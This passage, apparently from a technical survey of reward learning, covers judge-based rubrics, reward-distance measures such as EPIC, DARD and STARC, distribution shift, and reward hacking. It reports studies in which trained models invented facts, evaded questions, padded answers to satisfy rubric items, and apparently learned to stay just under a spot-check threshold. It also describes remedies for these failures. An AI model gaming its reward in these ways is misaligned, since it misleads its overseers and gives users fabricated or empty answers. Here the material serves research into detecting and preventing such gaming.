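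On 50 new dilemmas, the alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 for utilitarianism and from 0.207 to 0.657 for deontology. Virtue ethics started at 0.586 and did not improve. These are the best scores reached on those dilemmas at any point in training, so they are optimistic. A softmax converts the raw scores into shares across the three theories, which can magnify small differences, so the alignment score is not the share of dilemmas decided correctly.

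Researchers can also reward the reasoning behind a choice. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) used a judge to score moral reasoning from 0 to 4 and added half of that score to the points from the prisoner's dilemma. With the points in the table above, betraying a cooperator earns 1 point more than cooperating, so a cooperating reply needs a judge's score 2 points higher to make up the difference. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check the judge against human moral judgements.

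Other methods train without rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices under a moral utility function and trained GPT-4o to imitate them. The values are just as explicit, but the designers must be able to calculate the best choice beforehand.

### Is the text the specification, or the judge?

Bai and colleagues argue that written principles make the aims of training visible. Training on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of labels, and nobody can summarise their combined effect. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one of them, and the researchers can change it without collecting new labels.

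This argument is weaker for rubrics. Language models wrote the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, which contain about 155,000 items, and no one is likely to read them all. A critic can still look up the rubric for a disputed answer, which isn't possible with a set of preference labels.

The more serious objection is that the agent trains on the judge's verdicts, not on the text itself. If two judges understand "safe" differently, the same sentence produces two different rewards. An and Du's utilitarian model, for instance, learned Claude Sonnet 4's interpretation of what utilitarianism recommends.

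In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested how closely model judges agree with people, using 438 pairs of replies that they had ranked themselves. Their largest models, especially when reasoning step by step, did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Judges have become far more capable since, but Shan and Shao cite later work in which judges' scores for broad qualities such as helpfulness had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.3 to 0.4 with human consensus. If there are no ties, judges and people put 65% to 70% of pairs in the same order. Shan and Shao also cite a study in which judges were inconsistent across languages, with an agreement of about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

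Rubrics help judge models agree with people. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that practitioners had approved, made a worse version of each, and asked judges of different sizes to score both. Every judge identified the better answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. The choice of judge still affected the scores of the models trained with them, which ranged from 0.220 to 0.254 without rubrics and from 0.250 to 0.279 with them. Rubrics therefore raised the scores but narrowed the spread only slightly.

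Shan and Shao consider it well established that the wording and layout of a criterion can change a judge's scores. There is less evidence on how much a small change in a principle affects the model trained on it, and the rewriting by Bai and colleagues is only an informal example. People are sensitive to wording too. When crowdworkers were told to prefer explanations over refusals, instead of choosing the more harmless reply, the measured gap in harmlessness between two of the older models shrank considerably. The researchers believe the new instructions were the reason.

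One response is to write items that leave the judge less to interpret. "Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours" allows far less disagreement than "is safe". Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of generic items. But the narrower the items, the more their writer has to think of everything that matters. A reply that recommends the right dose of the wrong drug could still meet several of the items above.

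How the judge applies a principle can also change during training, either because the judge is being updated or because the replies it scores are changing. Shan and Shao propose having the judge rescore a fixed set of replies at intervals and measuring how well the new scores correlate with the original ones. Nobody has yet validated this measure. It could show that a judge had started to apply "respectful" differently, but people would have to score the same replies to detect that the judge had misapplied the word from the start.

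## How far is a learned reward from the true one?

When researchers know the true reward, as they do in a simulation, the most direct check on a learned one is to train an agent on it and measure the agent's *regret*, the true reward its policy loses compared with the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that training is slow and that a bad result may come from the training algorithm instead of the reward. A good result can also hide errors. For the traveller who weights efficiency at 2 and sustainability at 1, the highway totals −5.4, the city −5.6 and the country road −6.3. Suppose a learned reward keeps the highway first but wrongly ranks the country road above the city. The agent still takes the highway, so its regret is zero, but if the highway closes, it will take the country road, which is the worst route. Gleave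 and colleagues therefore looked for a way to compare two reward functions without training an agent.

### Differences that do not matter

Some differences between rewards have no effect on behaviour. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every total by that number, so the ranking of totals stays the same. *Potential shaping* also leaves behaviour unchanged, because the terms it adds cancel from one step to the next when the rewards are summed.

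Suppose a delivery van moves between a depot and a shop, and at each step it either drives to the other place or stays where it is. The table gives three reward functions for it.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depot to shop | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Shop to depot | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Shop, stay | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The true reward pays 8 points on delivery. The shaped reward pays 4 points for each drive, so a round trip earns 8 points under both. To construct a shaped reward, a designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, its *potential*, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move:

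R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Without a discount (γ = 1), potentials of 4 for the depot and 0 for the shop turn the true reward into the shaped one. Over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total reward changes only by the last potential minus the first. With a discount, they still cancel, and the last potential's contribution shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer.

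Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are best. Any other added term changes them for some reward in some environment. Designers use shaping to give an agent earlier feedback, for example by rewarding it for getting closer to its goal. In runs that stop after a fixed number of steps, like those in the firefighting simulation, the potential of the last state can still affect the total reward. For example, a van that starts at the depot and stops at the shop scores 4 points less under the shaped reward than under the true one.

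Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if scaling and shaping can turn one into the other.

### Why plain error misleads

A common way to measure error is to square the differences, average them and take the square root. By this measure, the shaped reward is 2.8 away from the true one and the faulty reward only 2.5. But the shaped reward leads to the same deliveries as the true one. The faulty reward gives the van 5 points a step for waiting at the shop, while round trips average only 4, so a van trained on it would make one delivery and then stay at the shop.

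*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme case. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 creates a huge error without changing behaviour. Dividing it by 1,000 instead makes it almost equal to its negative, even though the two lead to opposite behaviour.

### EPIC, step by step

Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It removes any shaping from both rewards and then checks how well they correlate.

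The first step replaces each reward with a standardised one:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. In the van example, with no discount, the formula starts with the reward for a move, adds the average reward for moves from its destination, and subtracts the average reward for moves from its starting point and the average of all rewards. Shaping disappears because a higher potential at the shop makes arriving there more rewarding and leaving it less rewarding by the same amount.

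Under the true reward, moves from the depot average 4, moves from the shop average 0, and all moves average 2. Driving to the shop therefore becomes 8 + 0 − 4 − 2 = 2, and driving back becomes 0 + 4 − 0 − 2 = 2.

| Move | True, standardised | Shaped, standardised | Faulty, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, stay | −2 | −2 | −3.25 |
| Depot to shop | 2 | 2 | 3.25 |
| Shop to depot | 2 | 2 | −1.75 |
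| Shop, stay | −2 | −2 | 1.75 |

The second step computes the correlation ρ between two standardised columns and turns it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the correlation, and so the distance, unchanged. The true and shaped rewards are at distance 0. The true and faulty rewards have a correlation of 0.29, which gives a distance of 0.60, not much below the 0.71 for unrelated rewards.

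Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the EPIC distance unchanged. This is harmless in the endless, discounted tasks that Gleave and colleagues assume, but in tasks that end, such a constant can keep an agent from finishing, as an earlier example showed. The EPIC distance in that example would be zero if the comparison covered only the steps before the goal.

### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

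Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) / (1 − γ) × EPIC distance

K depends on the sample of moves used for the comparison, and is large if the best policies for the two rewards rely on moves that are rare in that sample. The regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, even in environments where the same actions have different effects.

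As a numerical estimate, though, the bound can be very loose. The firefighting simulation has 400 states and five actions, so a sample that covers every combination of state, action and next state equally can have a K of 400 × 5 × 400 = 800,000. With the discount factor of 0.7 that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use, the bound is about 43 million times the distance. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 2/0.3, or about 6.7 points, so the bound is uninformative until the distance falls below about two ten-millionths. A sample restricted to plausible moves would give a tighter bound.

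Regret has no matching lower bound, so a large EPIC distance doesn't always mean high regret. If the next state were random regardless of the agent's action, for instance, every policy would do equally well and regret would be zero for any learned reward. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, only one of them makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, which reflects a difference that training without slipping would miss.

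To test whether the distance predicts performance in practice, the researchers learned rewards for a maze in which an agent has to get around a wall. They then trained new agents on each reward, both in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | True return, same maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
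| Direct reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, reward for states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, reward for states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance clearly separates the good rewards from the bad ones but is less informative among the good ones. The reward learned from comparisons is almost twice as far from the true reward as the one learned from labels, yet it led to a similar return in the first maze and a better one in the second.

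The measured distance also depends on which moves the sample contains. A reward called Mirage was designed to match the true one except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Agents trained on Mirage did very badly, with a return of −30.4. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on a sample of random behaviour and 0.00005 on an expert's behaviour, because both rarely came near the spot. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.40. The mixture worked better because the expert behaviour led past the wall and the random behaviour then led off the path.

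### DARD and impossible moves

In its first step, EPIC pairs states at random. On a road map, many of these pairs would require a car to jump across the city. A reward model's training data doesn't include such moves, so its scores for them are close to arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid this problem. It keeps EPIC's second step but changes the averages in the first:

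C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. A model of the environment supplies both. The last term can still include impossible moves, because S″ is chosen to be reachable from s′, not from S′. These moves are usually much closer to possible ones than EPIC's random pairs are.

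The researchers tested both measures on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. The figures below are for a sample of random behaviour.

| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Correct for possible moves, random noise for impossible ones | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned from direct labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
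| Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Measured by EPIC, the reward learned from comparisons is slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from labels, although agents trained on the comparison reward did far worse. DARD correctly ranks the comparison reward as farther from the true one, but the difference of 0.014 gives little indication of how much worse those agents did.

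DARD assumes that the environment will keep working much as it did when the model was built. It also works poorly where neighbouring moves have similar rewards, as they do for a robot that moves in tiny steps and gets a little more reward for each bit of progress. Small errors in the reward model can then be larger than the real differences between rewards. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a bound on regret.

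### STARC and bounds on both sides

Skalse and colleagues showed that a third kind of difference between rewards doesn't matter once the environment is known. Suppose a turn is equally likely to lead to a green light or a red one. A reward of 2 for green and 0 for red gives the same average reward as 1 for either, so it doesn't change the choice between this turn and another. EPIC does not remove this difference, because the odds could change in another environment.

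STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of measures that remove it. Each of them standardises the two rewards, divides each result by its overall size, and measures how far apart they are. One way to standardise uses a fixed policy, such as acting at random:

C(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from following the fixed policy, starting in s. The result is how much better it is to take action a first than to act at random from the start. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and a van that acts at random has an expected total of 6 points from the depot and 2 from the shop. Driving to the shop then scores 8 + 0.5 × 2 − 6 = 3, and driving back scores 0 + 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1. The drive back has a positive score, even though its true reward is 0, because it makes the next delivery possible.

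The guarantees cover any switch between policies that does not lower the learned reward, not just the switch to the final trained policy. Skalse and colleagues measure the regret of a switch as the true reward lost, divided by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. They proved that the worst-case regret lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance, so it is small exactly when the distance is small. Any other measure with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

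| Measure | Uses the environment's dynamics | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC (2020) | No | Yes, relative to the size of the rewards | No |
| DARD (2022) | Yes | None proved | No |
| STARC (2023) | Yes | Yes, relative to the gap between the best and worst policy | Yes |

The difference between the two upper bounds matters when rewards are large but all policies earn nearly the same amount. If every policy earns between 999 and 1,000 points, losing 1 point is the worst possible result, but it looks negligible compared with the size of the rewards.

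To compare the measures, Skalse and colleagues generated small random environments with 32 states and four actions, and 49,152 pairs of random rewards. When all three measures used the same way of measuring size and distance, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC measure described above. Squaring these correlations shows that EPIC and DARD each account for about 61% of the variation in regret, and STARC for about 73%. Another way of measuring size and distance raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Changing how EPIC measures them lowered its correlation to 0.052 in one version.

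These conditions suited STARC because the environments were small and their dynamics were known exactly. In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be far off. On the robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimated distance between the true reward and its opposite was 1.71, on a scale that ends at 2. The researchers note that the rewards were still in the expected order.

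### What later work has found

Yu and colleagues describe three ways to evaluate a reward model: training a policy, inspecting the reward itself, and computing a distance with EPIC, DARD or STARC. They recommend using several together. EPIC is still in use. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) scores predicted rewards with a simplified version that uses only the correlation formula and applies to rewards that depend only on the state.

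The most recent evidence is less encouraging. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied systems like Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward as code and revises it after each round of training. It measured the EPIC distance between these rewards and the benchmark's own reward, which the language model never saw. On ten manipulation tasks, the distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But within a task, the distance had almost no relation to how well the trained robots scored. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on four movement tasks. If a smaller distance meant a better score, it would be clearly negative. Revising the rewards also rarely brought them closer to the benchmark's. Over five rounds on the manipulation tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task,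 and rose in 10.

This does not contradict the theorem, because distances of 0.2 are much too large for the bound to be informative. The sample may also have been too narrow, since it came only from policies that already did the task well and so contained little of the clumsy behaviour a robot shows early in training. Mirage shows how much such a sample can miss. Another reason is that a reward can make a task easier to learn without resembling the benchmark's reward. Together with the maze results, this suggests that EPIC can distinguish a sensible reward from a useless one but is a poor guide to which of several sensible rewards is best.

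*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the measure that helped people design rewards for the moon lander. The coefficient compares how the learned and true rewards rank a large set of trajectories. The paper uses it rather than training policies because training would be resource-intensive in its environments and would test only the trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest.

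### Why checking one value at a time is not enough

Doubling the learned reward doesn't change any of these measures. That is right for a reward used on its own, but not for a value reward, because its scale affects choices once it is added to other rewards, as the change in the unit of time showed earlier.

Suppose a learner recovers sustainability exactly but doubles every efficiency score. Taken separately, each value reward is at distance zero from the truth and ranks all trips correctly. The table shows what happens when a traveller combines them. The distances come from applying EPIC's correlation formula to the totals of the three routes. Gleave and colleagues also tested this simpler measure and found that it can fail when trips start in different places, but here all the routes share a start and a destination, so shaping cannot distort the result.

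| Weights for efficiency and sustainability | Distance | Best route, true rewards | Best route, learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | City | City |
| 2 and 1 | 0.21 | Highway | City |
| 1 and 1 | 0.33 | Highway | Highway |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | Highway | Highway |

Under the learned rewards, the city route overtakes the highway when the efficiency weight is about 1.3 times the sustainability weight, instead of about 2.7 times under the true rewards. Anyone whose weights fall between these two ratios gets the wrong route, and testing each value on its own can't reveal the error. A larger distance between the learned and true rewards doesn't always mean a worse choice. In the table, the distance is greatest at equal weights, but the best route there is still the highway.

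Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting a learned grounding as equivalent to the true one only if both rank every pair of trajectories in the same order under every weighting they allow. Their ranking test, described earlier, approximates this with a sample of pairs and weightings. The test can detect a doubled efficiency reward only through weightings that mix values. Seven of the ten weightings for the roads did so, as did four of the six for the fires.

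Smaller errors of scale are harder to catch. If the efficiency scores were only 10% too large, the ratio at which the city overtakes the highway would fall from about 2.7 to 2.4. A test with a ratio of 2 would miss the error on this pair of routes, though it might catch it on another pair whose order changes at a ratio closer to 2. The test also counts only how many pairs change order and doesn't measure how much true reward a traveller loses as a result.

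The two approaches could be combined. A traveller's weighted sum is a reward function, so researchers could compute its STARC distance from the true one for many weightings and report the largest. The regret bounds would then apply to each traveller tested. A simpler check is to compare the learned gaps between trips with the true ones. In this example, the learned gaps are twice the true ones for efficiency but equal to them for sustainability, which shows that the two learned rewards are not on the same scale.

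Whether the mismatch does harm depends on where the weights come from. As with the halved safety scores, a learner that infers the weights from behaviour can compensate, here by arriving at 1 and 1 instead of 2 and 1. An agent with these weights would take the highway, as the traveller does, but anyone who read them as the traveller's priorities would wrongly conclude that the traveller cares equally about efficiency and sustainability. If the traveller had instead stated weights of 2 and 1 in a questionnaire, the agent would combine them with the doubled scores and drive through the city.

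## Why can a reward that passes its tests still produce bad behaviour?

Researchers usually test a reward model on trajectories like those it learned from. An agent then trains on the model's scores and changes its behaviour to get higher ones, which can take it into situations that were rare or missing in the test. This mismatch between test and use is a form of *distribution shift*. It is a particular problem for learned rewards because training steers the agent towards high scores, and some of the highest may be mistakes.

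Suppose 100 routes connect two towns. For 99 of them, the true totals run evenly from −5 to −10. The last route floods and has a true total of −20. Two reward models each make a single mistake:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Scores the flooded route −4 instead of −20 | Scores the best route −21 instead of −5 |
| Average error per route | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 98% | 98% |
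| Route the agent takes | The flooded one | The second best |
| Regret | 15 | 0.05 |

A test on randomly chosen routes cannot distinguish these models, and 98% is close to what the learned firefighting rewards achieved in their ranking test. But an agent trained on model A takes the flooded route every time, while an agent trained on model B takes a route almost as good as the best. Overrating a bad option tends to do more harm than underrating a good one, because the agent seeks out the overrated option and can often find a substitute for the underrated one.

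### How far a test result carries over

If training makes no situation more than C times as common as it was in the test, the average error can grow by a factor of at most C. The flooded route makes up 1% of the test and 100% of the agent's trips under model A, so C is 100. Multiplying the average test error of 0.16 by 100 gives 16, the full error on that route. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for errors in a learned policy, with an extra term for situations that are missing from the data or become more than C times as common, where a low test error doesn't guarantee a low error after training.

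The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this shift. Without it, Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. By the earlier formula, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two options by exp(difference in score / β), where β is the penalty's strength. Under model A, the flooded route scores 1 point more than the best real route. An agent that starts out choosing all routes equally often ends up taking the flooded route 2.7 times as often as the best real one at β = 1, 148 times as often at 0.2, and 22,000 times as often at 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds more generally that the effect of errors in the learned reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

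*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that ordinary prediction error is a poor match for what a reward model has to do. It derives guarantees on regret from a weighted error, in which mistakes count for more if the optimised policy is likely to encounter them. In practice, nobody knows these weights when people label the data, because the weights depend on the reward learned from those labels.

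An imperfect reward does not always lead to bad behaviour. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, the outcome depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that training will select.

### Firefighters trained on a fixed dataset

The grouping experiments with simulated firefighters are a real example. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared how well three methods predicted preferences. Their earlier method learns from a fixed dataset, while PbMORL and their new method collect answers during training. The team also scored the resulting policies with the true reward.

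Each method produces several policies, one for each set of weights, so its score has to cover a range of trade-offs. *Hypervolume* does this by treating each policy as a point on a graph, with its average professionalism total on one axis and its average proximity total on the other. Each point forms a rectangle with the origin, and the hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, with overlaps counted once. Policies at (4, 6) and (6, 3) have rectangles of 24 and 18 that overlap by 12, so their hypervolume is 30. Adding a policy at (5, 5) would raise it to 32 because it offers a new compromise, while adding one at (3, 3) would not change it. A policy with a negative total on either value adds no area.

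The last column of the table gives the largest amount of true reward that a person could lose, whatever their weights, by relying on the learned policies instead of the best ones.

| Source of the reward | Preferences matched | Hypervolume | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | | 40.5 | 0 |
| Fixed dataset | 91.5% | 0 | 45.1 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 35.4 | 0.7 |
| New method | 96.8% | 39.0 | 0.1 |

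The rewards learned from the fixed dataset and by PbMORL matched almost the same share of preferences on held-out pairs. But PbMORL's policies covered 87% of the reference area, while the policies trained on the fixed-dataset reward covered none of it. In all ten repetitions, every fixed-dataset policy had a total of zero or less on at least one value.

The size of the loss suggests what these agents did. Good runs take about ten steps and end when the fire is out and everyone is safe. Each step earns at most 1 point, so the best total is about 10 or less, and a loss of 45 means a total of about −35 or worse. To score that low, an agent has to spend most of the 50 allowed steps, at −1 each, on pointless actions or on continuing after the firefighter is incapacitated.

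A small error could produce this result. Suppose the learned reward for evacuating an empty building were +0.3 instead of −1. Repeating that action 40 times would add 12 points to the learned total, more than a successful run earns, and subtract 40 from the true total. The agent would then maximise its learned reward by repeating the action and never finishing the job.

The held-out pairs were unlikely to reveal such an error because they came from the same runs as the training pairs. Each simulated firefighter had 200 runs, of which four fifths were nearly optimal and the rest were random, so few would have shown an agent repeating one useless action.

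In the driving task, rewards learned from the fixed dataset matched only 77.1% of preferences. The resulting policies reached 45% of the reference hypervolume on average, and results varied widely between repetitions. PbMORL reached 99% and the new method 97%, even though the new method matched slightly more preferences.

### What else differed between the methods

The researchers attribute the failure to rewards that did not generalise to the situations agents reach. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the methods also received very different amounts of data. The fixed dataset had about 1,500 training pairs, while the new method collected about 1.3 million during training and PbMORL had about 1.5 million. A fixed dataset of a million pairs might have done much better, especially if it included more kinds of bad behaviour.

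PbMORL and the new method also differ in several ways, any of which could explain the new method's higher hypervolume. PbMORL has no initial dataset, so the researchers let it train for 250,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its questions cover weights other than people's own, and it gives no priority to learning what the values mean.

The method's policies were good, but in the firefighting task only 47% of the policies for its groups lay exactly on the reference set of best trade-offs, compared with 41% for PbMORL. Some groups with different weights also got the same policy.

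### Training a second agent on the same reward

The researchers also tested the methods differently. They trained new policies on the finished fixed-dataset reward, whereas the policies for PbMORL and the new method had trained alongside their rewards. Earlier experiments suggest that this difference matters. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from comparisons while an agent trained, then froze each reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

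One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. They trained the first agent for between 1 million and 8 million steps, keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training made the first agent better and the second agent worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the compared clips showed good running, so the researchers suspect that the reward model learned little about bad running, which is what a new agent does at first. Asking for feedback during training can thus narrow the data as well as update them, and a reward that worked for the first agent may not be safe to reuse.

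In a simpler task, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. The first agents rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data about the other one and sometimes gave parts of it very high scores. Some new agents went there and earned almost no actual reward. When the researchers averaged an *ensemble* of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first.

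Averaging helps because separate models tend to make different errors about places missing from their training data. Suppose the errors are independent across models and across 50 unvisited places, and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a place attracts the agent if its score is more than 2 points too high. A single model makes at least one error that large 68% of the time. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance of any error that large to about 0.02%. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five models share.

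McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple. Training the first agent for longer did not clearly make the problem worse in the two-room task.

### Reward hacking in language models

In language-model training, *over-optimisation* means that the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers measure it by training the language model with a weaker reward model and checking its answers with a stronger one, called the *gold* reward.

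In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) provide the closest language-model parallel to the two models of the flooded route. They trained one reward model based on Qwen and another based on Llama, two families of open models, until both picked the better answer in 79.8% of held-out pairs. They then used each reward model to train a small model from each family, and asked the trained models factual questions as well as questions about studies, laws and companies that do not exist.

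| Language model | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None yet | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Two reward models had the same test accuracy but led to different bad behaviour. Neither could check facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, so the model trained on it learned to make things up. The other favoured answers that explained how to look something up, which taught its model to avoid answering.

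Wang and colleagues also calculated how much of the rise in the learned score had no counterpart in the gold score:

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in learned score)

If the learned score rises by 2 and the gold score by 1, the share is 50%. By the end of training, the share was between 41% and 66%. The gold score levelled off but hardly fell, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their gold score is the average of two larger reward models' scores, so it is only a stand-in for human judgement.

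Some errors had little effect on behaviour. The two reward models could not detect when an answer wrongly agreed with the user, but they gave no extra points for agreeing, and the language models did not become more likely to agree.

Rewards based on written criteria can still have this problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested it on different health questions. Scores from GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied rubric items about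 structure but added little content.

The damage can also start very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while its training score rose. After all 476 steps, its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training. Its answers had more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average.

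### Fresh feedback

The most direct remedy is to collect judgements on the model's current answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses old comparisons. As the language model changes, the method retrains the reward model and gives more weight to comparisons of answers that the language model has become more likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and dialogue. The method requires the probability of each answer under the starting model, and reweighting cannot add information about kinds of answers missing from the old data.

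Wang and colleagues tried spot-checking answers during training. When an answer was checked, its gold score replaced its learned score, and it lost further points if the learned score was much too high. They varied how often they checked and how large the penalty was, but kept the product of the two constant. Without checks, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's 66.6% of the time, according to two judge models. This win rate rose to 67.2% when they checked 2% of answers with a severe penalty, and to 71.4% when they checked 20% with a mild one. They think rare, heavy penalties help less because a few answers then dominate each update.

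Checking only suspicious answers, those that one reward model scored much higher than another did, gave 73.1% with fewer checks. There was weak evidence that the language model was learning to stay just below the threshold for a check. All these checks require a better source of judgement than the reward model, and for human values that source is ultimately people.

Training the reward model on more comparisons at the start also helps. When Wang and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers, the unbacked share fell from 42% with a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% with one trained on 80,000.

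### Uncertainty estimates

Another remedy is to score each answer with an ensemble of reward models and give the agent the lowest score. When Wang and colleagues tried this with two models from different families, the win rate was 61.4%, lower than with no remedy, and the average answer grew to 728 tokens (words or parts of words). Taking the lower score doesn't protect against a feature that both models overrate. A direct penalty on length did slightly worse, with a win rate of 60.4%.

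Duan and colleagues build uncertainty into a single reward model by giving each of its non-negative hidden factors a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. With 40,000 training comparisons, the model predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

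The evidence from training language models on this reward is more mixed. The paper reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 percentage points over the two starting models on eight benchmarks, but the eight scores in the same table give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Two thirds of the first model's gain comes from one trivia benchmark, and the second model lost 12 points on a test of common sense. Two human experts preferred the first model's answers after training in 51% of comparisons and its answers before training in 31%. That is a real improvement, but it does not show how much an ordinary reward model would have improved the answers.

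### Limits on information

Another approach limits what information the reward model can use. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train the model to compress each answer into an internal description that predicts people's preferences, with a penalty for keeping any other information about the answer. The aim is to discard features, such as length, that have nothing to do with quality.

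Answers that hacked the reward usually lay far from the starting model's answers in this compressed space, so the researchers penalise that distance during training. The usual penalty applies to any change in word probabilities, even when the meaning stays the same. A penalty in the compressed space leaves the model freer to rephrase. The share of unusually distant answers can also signal when to stop training.

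Compression cannot remove a misleading feature that predicts people's choices. If annotators tended to prefer longer answers, length would help predict their choices, so the description would keep it. The distance penalty would probably also miss a fault that the starting model already had. The Qwen model in Wang and colleagues' study invented details in 83% of cases before any reinforcement learning, so inventing them in 97% of cases might not look unusual.

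### Removing the features that training exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, work backwards from a model that has already learned to hack its reward. Their method uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning:

1. A new reward model learns to pick out the trained model's answer from among several by the starting model. Its scores reveal what training favoured.
2. A second network splits each score into a sum of contributions from features that people can interpret, such as hedging or stock phrases of refusal.
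3. The researchers compare each feature's contribution in known examples of hacking with its usual contribution. A feature that usually adds 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.5 in hacked answers is 3 standard deviations above normal. The method flags anything above 2.
4. The language model trains again on a reward that ignores or penalises the flagged features.

The table compares other remedies with the version that penalises these features. The gap is the difference between the learned score and the gold score.

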